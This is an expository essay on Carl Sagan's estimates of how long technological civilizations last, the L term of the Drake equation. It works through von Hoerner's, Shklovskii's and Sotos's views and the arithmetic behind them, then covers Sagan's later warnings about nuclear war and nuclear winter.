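# Carl Sagan on the lifetime of technological civilizations and self-destruction

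## The Drake equation and what its last term measures

Carl Sagan (1934–1996) was an American astronomer who taught at Harvard and later Cornell, and became famous with the television series *Cosmos* in 1980. From 1962 until his death, he argued that the number of civilizations in the Galaxy depends mainly on how long they last after acquiring powerful technology, and that many may destroy themselves within decades.

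Sagan made the argument with an equation written by the radio astronomer Frank Drake. In 1960 Drake used an antenna at Green Bank, West Virginia, to search for artificial signals from two nearby Sun-like stars for 200 hours. In November 1961 he brought about ten astronomers, biologists and engineers to Green Bank for two days to discuss the search for other civilizations. *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck* (Shostak, 2009) recounts that Drake composed the equation as the meeting's agenda.

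Sagan attended, as did Philip Morrison, a physicist who had proposed a radio search with Giuseppe Cocconi in 1959. In their article, reprinted in the magazine Cosmic Search (1979), they wrote that nobody knew how long a scientific society lasts, a gap that would trouble later researchers too. But they saw no good reason to deny that some might last as long as geological time.

The Drake equation is a product of seven factors:

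N = R∗ × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy able to communicate now. The values below for every factor except L come from Sagan's *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963), which is based on a talk he gave in November 1962.

| Factor | Meaning | Sagan's value |
|---|---|---|
| R∗ | Stars formed in the Galaxy per year, on average | 10 |
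| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 1 |
| n_e | Planets per planetary system suitable for the origin of life | 1 |
| f_l | Fraction of suitable planets on which life begins | 1 |
| f_i | Fraction of living planets that produce intelligent beings able to handle tools | 0.1 |
| f_c | Fraction of those on which a technical civilization arises | 0.1 |
| L | Mean number of years for which such a civilization stays able and willing to communicate | left open here |

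Sagan estimated the first number, the rate of star formation, by dividing about 100 billion stars by about 10 billion years, which gives about 10 a year. He used the average over the Galaxy's whole history because stars like the Sun live roughly as long as the Galaxy has existed, so a civilization alive today could orbit a star of almost any age. His evidence for planets was indirect. Stars a little hotter than the Sun spin fast and cooler ones spin slowly, with a sharp break between the two groups. Astronomers usually explained the slow spin by supposing that a young star transfers its rotation to a surrounding disc of gas, which then condenses into planets. More than 98 per cent of stars are in the slow group. Sagan counted two suitable planets in our own system, Earth and Mars, and halved the number because about half of all stars have stellar companions that might make planetary orbits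 too erratic for life.

There is less evidence for the terms that follow. Sagan set f_l at 1 because life seemed to have appeared quickly on the young Earth, and because he thought, without direct evidence, that it had probably begun at least twice in the solar system. He reasoned that intelligence took a long run of individually unlikely events to evolve, but is so useful that natural selection should tend to produce it wherever it can. Only one group of animals on Earth has combined it with skilled hands, and only recently, so he settled on one in ten. He reasoned the same way about technical civilization and got one in ten again.

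The product of the six numbers is 0.1, so N = 0.1 L. On these figures, a new technical civilization arises in the Galaxy every ten years.

The values chosen for the first six factors matter less than the value chosen for L. Drake's values for the six multiplied to about 1, which made N roughly equal to L, and according to *Length of time such civilizations release detectable signals into space, L* (2015) he first put L at 10,000 years. Drake and Sagan therefore differed by a factor of ten on the product of the other six. Published guesses at L, Shostak notes, range over a factor of 100,000. Sagan told a conference in 1971 that astronomers had to extrapolate from a single example for some of the other factors and from none for L. Earth's technical civilization has not ended, so it provides no completed lifetime.

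### Why N is a birth rate times a lifetime

The first six factors of the equation multiply to give the number of civilizations that arise each year. Multiplying that rate by the seventh, the average lifetime of a civilization, gives the number that exist at once. Similarly, a university that admits 1,000 students a year, who stay four years on average, has 4,000 students, whether they all stay four years or half leave after one year and half after seven.

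*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) derives the equation N = B × L, where N is the number of civilizations communicating today, B is the number born each year, and L is their mean lifetime. Let C(y) be the fraction still communicating y years after birth. Today's civilizations are this year's births, plus the survivors of last year's births, plus the survivors from the year before, and so on. N is therefore B times the sum of C(y) over all ages. That sum equals L because each civilization is counted once for every year it survives.

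The relation holds only in a steady state, when civilizations have appeared at a constant rate for much longer than a typical lifetime and now die out as fast as they appear. In the simplest version of Sotos's model, the population reaches 63 per cent of its final size after one mean lifetime and more than 99.9 per cent after ten. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, which is long enough to reach a steady state if civilizations last thousands or even millions of years, but not if they last billions, because the oldest ones would not have had time to accumulate.

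Sagan saw a different complication, that the factors may depend on N. Space travellers might seed lifeless planets, by accident or on purpose, and so raise f_l. Contact might lengthen L. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had suggested that advice on avoiding self-destruction would be among the first things one civilization sent to another. Strictly, N therefore appears on both sides of the equation. Sagan noted this but still treated the factors as constants, which seems fair given how roughly he knew them.

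### What L counts

Sagan defined L as the mean lifetime of a technical civilization that has both the capability for interstellar communication and the interest in it. This lifetime begins when a society can do radio astronomy, which on Earth had happened only a few years before he wrote, and ends when the society loses either the capability or the interest. L is easy to misread more broadly. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) observes that people usually take it to mean the average number of years before civilizations destroy themselves or come to some other bad end.

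A civilization can stop communicating in several ways, and extinction is only one. *Average Lifetime of Technological Civilization*, a set of University of Texas lecture notes, gives rough times for them. A civilization might give up trying to communicate after a few decades but otherwise continue as before. It might outgrow technology after centuries or millennia. It might exhaust its resources and return to a pre-technical culture after 100 to 1,000 years, or have a nuclear war within tens or hundreds of years. These spans overlap heavily, so even if we knew that L was 100 years, we wouldn't know whether most civilizations had collapsed or had survived and stopped transmitting.

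A civilization may stop releasing detectable signals without deciding to. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) describes how Earth has been fading as a strong radio source, and concludes that a civilization could be very long-lived and still have a short L. It also says that the meaning of L drifted over the years, from the lifetime of a civilization to the length of time it releases detectable signals. But Sagan's 1963 wording suggests that the narrower meaning was there nearly from the start, and that writers often dropped it when they discussed the dangers facing humanity.

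Sagan had a reason for not separating the two meanings. He thought a civilization with many flourishing neighbours was unlikely to stop communicating. If he was right, its communicating lifetime is close to its whole lifetime. But this assumes the neighbours exist, so it presupposes the large N that Sagan was trying to establish. In a nearly empty Galaxy, a civilization could listen for ten thousand years, hear nothing and sensibly stop.

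A further difficulty is that a civilization may collapse and recover, and so communicate in several separate stretches. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for our own civilization over 1,000 years. In each simulated year technology grows and resources shrink, and the civilization collapses if its resources run out or a random catastrophe strikes. In the scenarios with collapse, it then lies dormant for a set period of 20 to 100 years before starting again with part of its resources restored. The civilization was active for a share of its lifespan that ranged from about 0.38 to 1. At the low end, a civilization that lasts 1,000 years is active for about 380 of them, and the Drake equation should count only those active years. Blanco and colleagues chose the settings for collapse and recovery to fit the stories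 behind the scenarios, without data, so the range illustrates a possibility and isn't a forecast.

Their random catastrophes can be described by a hazard rate, the chance that a civilization that has lasted until now will end in the next unit of time, such as a year, although in their model a catastrophe ends only an active period. If the hazard rate is constant, the mean lifetime is one divided by that rate. A hazard of 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 1 per cent per century, gives a mean of 10,000 years. Half the civilizations will have ended by about year 6,900, because a minority that last much longer raise the mean above the median.

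Sotos calculates the hazard rate from the number of people or groups able to end civilization and the chance that each one will do so in a given year. If there are only two, as he counts the leaders of the United States and Russia, an even chance of lasting 1,000 years requires that each be no more than about 0.035 per cent likely to act in a given year. With a thousand times as many actors and the same individual probability, civilization has an even chance of lasting only about one year. The hazard rate may also change with a civilization's age, and if it falls steeply, the mean lifetime can be much longer than the typical one.

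### Von Hoerner's estimate

Von Hoerner, a German astronomer who joined the observatory at Green Bank in 1962, made the estimate that Sagan set out to answer. He published it in *Science* in 1961 as *The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations*. He assumed that a civilization's technical phase lasts a limited time, listed the ways it could end, and gave each a probability and a typical lifetime. The last column gives the product of the two.

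| How the technical phase ends | Probability | Lifetime in years | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 0.60 | 30 | 18 |
| Physical or spiritual degeneration and dying out | 0.15 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 0.20 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| No limit | 0 | – | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 6,523 |

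Von Hoerner's mean was therefore about 6,500 years. None of his probabilities is based on observation. In his table, nearly two thirds of civilizations perish within a century of reaching the technical phase, and they contribute only 23 years to the mean of 6,523. The other 6,500 years come from the 35 per cent that escape early destruction. The mean is more than 200 times the most common lifetime in the table, which is 30 years.

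The civilizations alive at any one time are skewed in the same way. With von Hoerner's figures, N = 0.1 L gives about 650 civilizations in the Galaxy at any moment. Only two or three of them are of the kinds that end in early destruction, although those kinds make up 65 per cent of all births, because the short-lived ones are nearly always already gone. So even if someone could count the living civilizations, we could learn very little from the count about how often civilizations destroy themselves.

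The mean lifetime can be long even if almost every civilization dies young. *The Drake Equation at 60* lists von Hoerner among early supporters of the search who felt that as many as 99 per cent of civilizations would destroy themselves before making contact. If 99 per cent do so after 30 years and the remaining 1 per cent last ten million years, the mean is about 100,000 years. That is some fifteen times von Hoerner's figure, in a Galaxy where self-destruction is far more common than he assumed in 1961. L depends mostly on whether any civilizations survive and how long they last.

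Von Hoerner later changed his estimate. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, Von Hoerner (1973) used 100,000 years, which he called "just a free guess", for the length of what he termed the technical state of mind. He expected a society's interests to change eventually, after which it would use technology only to keep things going. Assuming 2 billion habitable planets, each passing through one technical phase in 5 billion years, he calculated that there were 40,000 technical civilizations, with about 500 light-years between neighbours. He pointed out that this distance depends only on the cube root of L, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 makes the distance wrong by only a factor of ten.

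In 1961, though, he had assigned zero probability to a civilization lasting without limit. Sagan called the resulting estimates "very pessimistic" and put the mean lifetime at about ten million years.

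## Sagan's estimate of ten million years, 1962 to 1973

In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, Sagan reached ten million years by considering two extreme outcomes, without asking how long a typical civilization lasts. In one, a technical civilization destroys itself within about 100 years of becoming able to communicate between the stars. In the other, it learns to live with itself in that time and then lasts more than 100 million years. He left out intermediate lifetimes because he thought a civilization that survived that first century was unlikely to destroy itself later.

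Sagan saw "a sober possibility that L for Earth will be measured in decades", but he thought nations might also settle their differences for good, in which case L for Earth might reach geological timescales. He added that on some other planets a world government might have formed before anyone could build weapons of mass destruction.

With N = 0.1 L, N would be ten or fewer if every civilization destroyed itself early, and more than ten million if every civilization learned to live with itself. Sagan thought it a reasonable guess that "at least a few per cent" of civilizations never destroy themselves, lose interest in communicating, or succumb to a biological or geological catastrophe. Averaging over all civilizations, he took L to be about ten million years and N to be about a million. One star in 100,000 would then have an advanced civilization, and the nearest would be several hundred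 light-years away.

He gave no argument for the few per cent beyond saying it seemed more reasonable to him than von Hoerner's pessimism, yet he based further estimates on it. If each of a million civilizations launches one starship a year, the average star gets a visit every 100,000 years. Sagan expected explorers to favour inhabited systems, and he concluded that someone had probably visited Earth at least once in historical times. With von Hoerner's lifetime of about 6,500 years, the same calculation gives the average star one visit every 150 million years.

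### How a few survivors set the mean

Let s be the share of civilizations that survive, T the lifetime of the survivors, and t the lifetime of the rest. Then

L = s × T + (1 − s) × t

If 1 per cent of civilizations last a billion years and the other 99 per cent last 100 years, the long-lived civilizations contribute 10,000,000 years to the mean lifetime, L, and the rest contribute 99 years. L is therefore about ten million years, even though most civilizations last only a century. The table shows other combinations, all with t at 100 years.

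| Share that survive | Lifetime of survivors | L (rounded) | N (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 years | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion years | 1,100 years | 110 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion years | 100,000 years | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 million years | 1 million years | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 million |
| 1 in 10 | 100 million years | 10 million years | 1 million |

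Sagan's wording, that a few per cent of civilizations last more than 100 million years, fits his answer of ten million years only if the survivors last well beyond that minimum. Three per cent of 100 million is only three million, so the survivors would have to last about 330 million years. The difference hardly matters for an estimate this rough.

Sagan called von Hoerner very pessimistic, which is odd given these numbers. Von Hoerner assumed that 35 per cent of civilizations escape early destruction, about ten times as many as Sagan needed. They disagreed about how long the survivors last. Von Hoerner assumed that they degenerate or lose interest in technology after 10,000 to 30,000 years, while Sagan assumed that they last about as long as stars do.

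Sagan set out to count civilizations at least several hundred years ahead of ours, which excludes any that die in their first century. Strictly, he should therefore have put the few per cent that survive among the earlier factors and used the survivors' lifetime for L. The answer would be the same, because he would still multiply the same share by the same lifetime.

### Whether the danger falls

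The estimate depends on the danger falling very steeply after the first century. If it fell to 1 per cent per century and stayed there, surviving civilizations would last only 10,000 more years on average, and about one in 23,000 would last another 100,000 years. The chance of lasting ten million years would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 100,000 times, or roughly 1 in 10^436. For survivors to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to one in ten million per century.

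The hazard rate needn't fall suddenly. Suppose 90 per cent of civilizations destroy themselves in the first century, and the hazard rate then halves every century. Of those that remain at the start of each century, 68 per cent destroy themselves in the second, 44 per cent in the third and 25 per cent in the fourth. The losses keep shrinking, and 1 per cent of the original civilizations never destroy themselves. If the hazard rate levels off instead, L depends heavily on the level. At one in a million per century, the survivors would last about 100 million years on average, and L would be about one million years.

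Sagan had reasons to expect the risk of destruction to fall very low. He thought a long-lived society would exercise "self-selection on its members", so that genetic change couldn't erode the abilities its technology depends on. He also thought its engineers could cope with shifting continents and rising mountains, and that an extremely advanced community might even survive its sun becoming a red giant. These are decent reasons for discounting natural threats, but they have little to do with weapons. His only argument against self-destruction was that political conflicts would be settled, and he didn't explain why a settlement would hold for 100 million years despite technologies that nobody had yet invented.

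A better argument for a falling risk is that civilizations presumably differ in how likely they are to destroy themselves. The most dangerous ones destroy themselves first, so the average risk among the survivors falls with age, even if no single civilization becomes safer. On this view, the survivors could live with themselves all along and never had to learn how. But the argument still requires some civilizations to have a risk near one in ten million per century from the start, and nothing we know about our own history suggests that such a civilization is possible.

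Sotos gives a reason to expect the danger to rise. If E actors can end civilization, and each has a chance P per year of doing so, whether from malice, folly or accident, the mean lifetime in his model is less than 1/(E × P). He thinks biotechnology could raise E from two to thousands or millions. He argues that any technical species will want to cure its genetic diseases, and that anyone able to cure a genetic disease can also cause one.

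To estimate E, Sotos counted the people who wrote scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, some 180,000 of them on five or more articles. These are roughly the people who could use a genetic technique capable of ending civilization if someone discovered one. With 180,000 such people, a mean lifetime of ten million years would require each person's chance of using it to be below about one in 1.8 trillion per year. Sotos puts the median survival time of human civilization at decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. If the number of capable people grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

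This doesn't show that the hazard must stay high. No such technique exists yet, and Sotos holds E and P constant in his main model, which excludes the fall in hazard that Sagan expected. He accepts that better defences would reduce E, though he thinks defence generally lags behind attack. He would also count a civilization spread over several planets as several civilizations, since one attack might not reach them all. That gives Sagan a reply, because he spent most of the 1963 paper arguing that interstellar flight was physically possible.

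Sotos replies that a species will probably master biotechnology before it settles other planets. If so, L depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. With a median survival time of a century, about one civilization in a thousand survives for 1,000 years. If it took that long to become safe, and the survivors then lasted a billion years, L would be about one million years, a tenth of Sagan's figure but still far above von Hoerner's.

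### Survival through contact

Sagan gave two reasons for calling L a function of N. His own was that a civilization with flourishing neighbours is unlikely to stop communicating. The other was von Hoerner's suggestion that civilizations would tell one another how to avoid self-destruction. If von Hoerner was right, more civilizations would save more newcomers, so L and N would rise together. Sagan raised this possibility himself at a meeting in Stanford, California, in November 1975, according to the minutes of the *Workshop on Cultural Evolution* (1975).

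If there are only ten civilizations in the Galaxy, they are typically many thousands of light-years apart, and one that lasts a century will probably never hear from another. If there are a million, the nearest is several hundred light-years away. Because of this feedback, the same Galaxy could end up crowded or nearly empty, depending on whether enough early civilizations survived without help, and contact can't explain how the first ones did.

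Even in a crowded Galaxy, a civilization that may destroy itself within decades of building its first radio telescopes can't ask for advice and wait centuries for the answer. The advice must already be arriving when it starts to listen, so older civilizations would have to broadcast to planets long before anyone there could hear them. The newcomer must then understand the message and act on it. Sagan told the Stanford meeting that civilizations near us would probably be far more advanced than we are, and that we might be unable to decode their signals. He was probably right to leave the effect of such advice out of his estimate.

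### The book with Shklovskii

Sagan developed his views further in a book with Iosif Shklovskii, a leading Soviet astrophysicist. Gindilis and Gurvits (2019) recount in *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* that Shklovskii published *Universe, Life, Intelligence* in Russian in 1962 and that foreign publishers soon offered to translate it. Because the Soviet Union restricted direct translation, he and Sagan decided to present the English version as a joint work. Shklovskii joked in a letter that they were about as likely to meet as Earth was to receive an extraterrestrial cosmonaut.

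*Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966) consists of Shklovskii's text and about as much new material by Sagan. According to Gindilis and Gurvits, Sagan insisted that the American edition mark his additions clearly, so readers can tell who wrote what. The argument for ten million years was Sagan's, since he had published it alone in 1963. Sagan also wrote the passage, quoted on the book site Babelio, that calls him and Shklovskii "cautious optimists". He reasoned that a serious attempt at contact might be worthwhile if there were civilizations 10 or 20 light-years away, or much more advanced ones farther off, but not if the nearest were only at our own level and thousands of light-years away.

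The book puts the number of civilizations substantially ahead of ours at "between 50 thousand and one million", with average distances from a few hundred to about 1,000 light-years. If a new civilization arises every ten years, as Sagan had calculated, that range corresponds to an L of 500,000 to ten million years. His 1963 estimate is now at the top of the range. An L of 500,000 years would result if one civilization in 2,000, instead of one in 100, lasted a billion years.

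Shklovskii was, if anything, more hopeful than Sagan at this time, and had even suggested that the moons of Mars might be artificial. Sotos notes that Shklovskii, Sagan and von Hoerner all concluded that the precision of the Drake equation depends mainly on L.

### Byurakan and Shklovskii's reversal

In September 1971 the Byurakan observatory in Armenia hosted the first American–Soviet conference on communication with extraterrestrial intelligence. Sagan, Shklovskii, Drake, von Hoerner and Morrison attended. Sagan described the meeting a year later at a symposium in Boston, whose transcript Berendzen (1973) edited as *Life Beyond Earth and the Mind of Man*. Forty or fifty people had met for six days and spent about half the time on the factors of the Drake equation, without all agreeing. Sagan nevertheless thought it clear that the chances of finding someone justified a search.

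Sagan openly acknowledged that the numbers had little basis. *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck* quotes him as saying of the estimates at Byurakan that "we cannot pretend that these values are reliable". In Boston he said that people were making their estimates by the seat of their pants. He also called a million civilizations the most optimistic estimate "in the view of many", which was more guarded than his description of the same number in 1963. George Wald, a Harvard biologist on the same panel, asked whether advanced civilizations all build hydrogen bombs and wage cold wars. He said many people didn't quite see how our civilization would get through the next thirty years.

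Sagan told the Stanford meeting in 1975 that the biological and cultural terms of the equation were far more uncertain than the physical ones. In his 1963 paper, L had the widest range of any factor, from under 100 years to over 100 million. But L outweighs the other factors only if life and intelligence are fairly common. One possibility Sagan listed at Stanford was that a technological species depends on so many independent events that more than one is unlikely ever to emerge. In that case, we might be alone in the Galaxy even if L were a billion years.

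By then Shklovskii had reached that conclusion, which he announced in October 1975 at a seminar near Zelenchukskaya, in the northern Caucasus. According to Kukharenko's participant report, *A School-Seminar on the CETI Problem*, Shklovskii reasoned that there are fewer homes for civilizations because astronomers had found that far more stars belong to double or multiple systems than they once thought. Kukharenko found the view unassailable but thought it strange to hear "We are alone!" from the author of *Universe, Life, Intelligence*.

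Shklovskii published the argument in 1976. Mentsin (2021), in *The "Apostasy" of the Astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii*, gives his two main reasons. One was that places suitable for life were orders of magnitude rarer than astronomers had assumed. The other was that radio telescopes could already pick up artificial signals from several hundred light-years away, and nobody had found any. Shklovskii concluded that we are alone in our Galaxy, and perhaps in the local group of galaxies. Critics accused him of obscurantism and of losing faith in progress. He later called his former attitude "adolescent optimism".

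The argument from double stars is weaker than it looks, because Sagan had already halved his count of suitable planets to allow for them. If 90 per cent of stars had companions and none of those stars could support life, his million civilizations would fall to 200,000, not to one. The case for uniqueness must have had another basis, and Gindilis and Gurvits say that it rested largely on the absence of any "cosmic miracle", a visible sign of engineering on an astronomical scale. At this stage Shklovskii was pessimistic about how often civilizations arise, but not yet about how long they last.

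In his last paper, published in 1985, the year he died, Shklovskii gave up the idea that we are unique and proposed that intelligence is a dead end of evolution. The astrophysicist V. M. Lipunov describes the paper in *Super Ratio*, a page of the Russian journal Russkiy Pereplyot. About a billion species have lived on Earth, and only some two million remain. Shklovskii suggested that intelligence might be an overgrown trait, like the bulk of the dinosaurs, that is useful for a while and then fatal. Civilizations would pass through their phase of rapid technological growth so quickly that they would die before they could find one another.

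This is Sagan's first outcome with no survivors, and it allows almost no exceptions. At Sagan's birth rate, if one civilization in a million escaped and lasted a billion years, there would be about 100 such survivors in the Galaxy today. Shklovskii did not say what destroys every civilization. Lipunov doubted that nuclear war or ecological collapse could do so, because conditions differ so much from planet to planet, and he looked for a cause that would apply everywhere. He took up the suggestion that the universe is too simple, so an intelligent species works out the laws of nature within a few thousand years and then perishes because it has nothing left to understand.

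## Self-destruction in Cosmos and after, 1980 to 1996

In 1980 Sagan took the argument to the public with *Cosmos*, a thirteen-part television series with an estimated audience of 140 million. In the accompanying book, also called *Cosmos*, Sagan (1980) started from the number of stars in the Galaxy now, not the rate at which they form. He therefore replaced L with f_L, the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has a technical civilization.

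| Factor | Sagan's value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Galaxy | 400 billion | 400 billion stars |
| Fraction with planets | 1/3 | 130 billion planetary systems |
| Suitable planets per system | 2 | about 300 billion planets |
| Fraction of those on which life arises | 1/3 | about 100 billion |
| Fraction of those that ever produce a technical civilization | 1/100 | about 1 billion |

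The last value was Sagan's compromise between scientists who thought technical civilization follows quickly once complex animals exist and others who thought it unlikely even in ten or fifteen billion years. By these estimates, a billion planets have had a technical civilization at some time. Over ten billion years, that averages one new civilization every ten years, the same rate as in his 1963 estimate, although he had changed nearly every factor.

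Sagan estimated N, the number of civilizations alive now, by multiplying a billion planets by f_L, the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has a technical civilization. Earth had radio astronomy for only a few decades out of a few billion years, so its f_L was less than one hundred-millionth. If we destroyed ourselves tomorrow and this was typical, N would be about 10. Sagan also considered the case where 1 per cent of civilizations survive what he called technological adolescence, the period when a civilization can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to live safely with that power. In that case he took f_L to be about 1/100, which would make N about 10 million and put the nearest civilization about 200 light-years away.

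The low figure depends on Sagan's explicit assumption of destruction so complete that no other technical civilization, human or not, appears in the roughly five billion years before the planet's star dies. If each ruined planet instead produced a new civilization every ten million years, and each lasted a century, each planet would have 500 of them in five billion years. N would then be about 5,000, even though every civilization still destroyed itself.

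Sagan didn't spell out the premise behind the high figure. If 1 per cent of civilizations survive, f_L is 1/100 only if the survivors last about as long as their planet. Strictly, 1/100 is still about twice too high, because Earth took 4.6 billion years to produce a technical civilization and has only about half its life left. An error of a factor of two hardly matters here, though a factor of a thousand would. In this table, planets last ten billion years, and civilizations that don't survive adolescence last a century.

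| Share that survive | Lifetime of survivors | f_L | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | 1 in 50 million | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million years | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 billion years | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 billion years | 1 in 100 | 10 million |

Survivors that last a thousandth as long as their planet still last ten million years, but N falls from 10 million to about 10,000.

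Sagan concluded that the sky is full of messages unless self-destruction is "the overwhelmingly preponderant fate" of civilizations. Yet even in his hopeful case he assumed, as he had in 1963, that nearly every civilization destroys itself.

### The dream in "Who Speaks for Earth?"

Sagan presented the pessimistic case as a dream in *Who Speaks for Earth?* (1980), the last episode of *Cosmos*, which he wrote with Ann Druyan and Steven Soter. In the dream, he approaches a planet covered in lights, and the lights go out. He looks the planet up in a galactic encyclopaedia, which gives its people's chance of surviving a century as less than 1 per cent. Then Earth's television broadcasts stop. He finds the entry for humanity, reads the same figure, and realizes that there has been a nuclear war.

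The television series' figure of 1 per cent is a dramatic device, and Sagan gave no derivation for it. The book gives humanity a 40 per cent chance of surviving each century, also without a derivation, in an imaginary encyclopaedia entry that Sagan composed with the artist Jon Lomberg. If the risk is constant, 40 per cent per century means that civilization would last about 110 more years on average, and 1 per cent means about 22. Civilization would have had about a 66 per cent chance of lasting from 1980 to 2026 on the book's figure and about 12 per cent on the television one. Its survival slightly favours the book's figure.

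The safest civilization in the book's encyclopaedia is an interstellar one called "We Who Became One", with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each million years. At a constant risk, it would last another 100 million years on average, only a hundredth of a planet's lifetime. If all survivors were like this, N would be about 100,000 rather than the 10 million given in the same chapter.

### Inherited traits and the arms race

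Sagan's explanation of why a civilization might destroy itself began with evolution. He thought humans had inherited tendencies to aggression, ritual, submission to leaders and hostility to outsiders, but had also acquired compassion, love for their children, a desire to learn from history, and intelligence. He saw these later traits as our best hope of survival. In the book *Cosmos*, he placed murderous rage in an ancient "reptilian" part of the brain and our better impulses in newer layers. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned that picture, but his main point doesn't depend on it. Rage that once led a warrior in a small band to kill a few people could now kill billions because our weapons are so much more powerful.

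This does not fully explain why civilizations in general would destroy themselves. Sagan expected beings elsewhere to be astonishingly different from anything on Earth, so he had little reason to think they would share the inherited faults of one group of primates. His description of the arms race comes closer to a cause that other species would share. The Americans built the bomb because the Germans were working on it, the Soviets because the Americans had it, and then the British, French, Chinese, Indians and Pakistanis followed. Any species with rival groups that distrust one another could get into such a race, even if its individual members were gentle.

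Sagan also thought deterrence became more dangerous over time. A threat to start a nuclear war works only if the other side believes it, so leaders have a reason to seem a little irrational. He worried that anyone who pretends to be irrational for long enough will become so. He added that a handful of people can start a nuclear war, whereas a government must enrage a great many people at once to start a conventional one.

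Sagan wanted every nation to consider redesigning its economic, political, social and religious institutions, and people to extend their loyalties to the whole species. He also called for nuclear disarmament and serious research into the causes of war. In 1980 the United States spent $153 billion on its Department of Defense, 8,500 times the $18 million it spent on its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Sagan also cited the neuropsychologist James Prescott, who had compared 400 preindustrial societies and found that those that gave infants plenty of physical affection tended to be less violent. This was only a correlation, and Sagan said it needed more work, but he recommended that people hug their babies in the meantime.

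Sagan told anyone who called such changes impossible that slavery had almost disappeared, that women were gaining political and economic power, and that public revulsion had helped stop some wars of aggression. These were deep social changes, but ending slavery took about two centuries, and Sagan feared that humanity had only decades.

### Checking the weapons figures

Sagan estimated that all the bombs dropped on cities in the Second World War totaled two megatons, or two million tons of TNT, and that the American and Soviet arsenals held far more than 10,000 megatons. The arsenals therefore equaled at least 5,000 Second World Wars. He described this as one such war every second for a "lazy afternoon", though 5,000 wars at that rate would take only 83 minutes. His comparison to a million Hiroshima bombs is right, since a million bombs of 13 kilotons make 13,000 megatons.

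Sagan's claim that one ordinary warhead matches the energy of all the bombs dropped in the Second World War doesn't hold up so well, because it requires a typical warhead of two megatons. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, gave the typical yield as about half a megaton, which fits his total of about 10,000 megatons in some 18,000 strategic warheads. Equal energy also doesn't mean equal destruction, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly as the cube root of the yield. The 100,000 twenty-ton bombs in his comparison would flatten nearly fifty times the area that a single two-megaton bomb would. Still, the world had fewer than 2,500 cities of over 100,000 people, so there were about seven strategic warheads for each.

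### Richardson's statistics of war

The book also has an estimate of how long we might wait for a war that kills everyone. Sagan took it from the work of Lewis Richardson, a British meteorologist who collected data on hundreds of wars fought between 1820 and 1945. Richardson gave each war a magnitude equal to the base-10 logarithm of its death toll, so a war of magnitude 3 kills a thousand people and one of magnitude 6 kills a million. The Second World War, with about 50 million dead, had a magnitude of 7.7. Richardson found that the larger the war, the longer the average wait for one.

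Sagan extended Richardson's curve to the whole human population, then 4.5 billion, or magnitude 9.7. In the text he dated the result to "the thirtieth century or so". The caption to his graph instead uses magnitude 10, or ten billion people, and adds a thousand years to 1820 to get 2820.

Either way, the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Killing everyone would take 90 times as many deaths as the worst war in the data, and the curve may not keep its shape that far out. Adding a thousand-year wait to 1820 to get 2820 is also misleading. If wars come at random, an average wait of a thousand years means roughly a 10 per cent chance of such a war in every century, including the first.

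Sagan thought nuclear weapons had shortened the wait by an unknown amount, perhaps to a few decades. An average wait of 30 years would leave about a 4 per cent chance of surviving a century, much closer to the television figure than to the 40 per cent in his book. He suggested comparing wars before and after 1945 to see how far the curve had moved, but he didn't make the comparison himself.

### Nuclear winter

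In 1980 Sagan thought the dust from a nuclear war would cool the Earth "a little", though enough to damage harvests. He changed his mind after work that began with Mars. In 1971 the spacecraft Mariner 9 found the planet covered by a dust storm. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the upper air and left the ground much colder than usual. Sagan and four colleagues, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, applied the same physics to the dust from nuclear explosions on Earth and the smoke from burning cities.

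The main case that Sagan and his colleagues modelled was a 5,000-megaton war, with a fifth of the megatonnage used on cities and industry. Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983), published in the magazine Parade, reported that daylight in the model fell to a few per cent of normal, and that land temperatures away from the coasts dropped to −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. A 100-megaton war fought entirely over cities was almost as bad because of the smoke. Sagan went to the popular press in October 1983, about two months before the technical paper appeared in *Science*, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

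The television episode had already portrayed a war with no human survivors, but the research gave Sagan a mechanism for such an outcome. He now wrote of "a real possibility" of human extinction. *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (1983), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and others, says more cautiously that extinction "cannot be excluded". Sagan admitted that the effects might be milder than he had calculated, but thought it at least as likely that scientists had missed something worse.

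Extinction mattered to Sagan because it would prevent future generations from being born. He estimated that some 500 trillion people were still to come if the population stayed the same and humanity lasted ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. He therefore considered extinction about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. He wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a nuclear winter.

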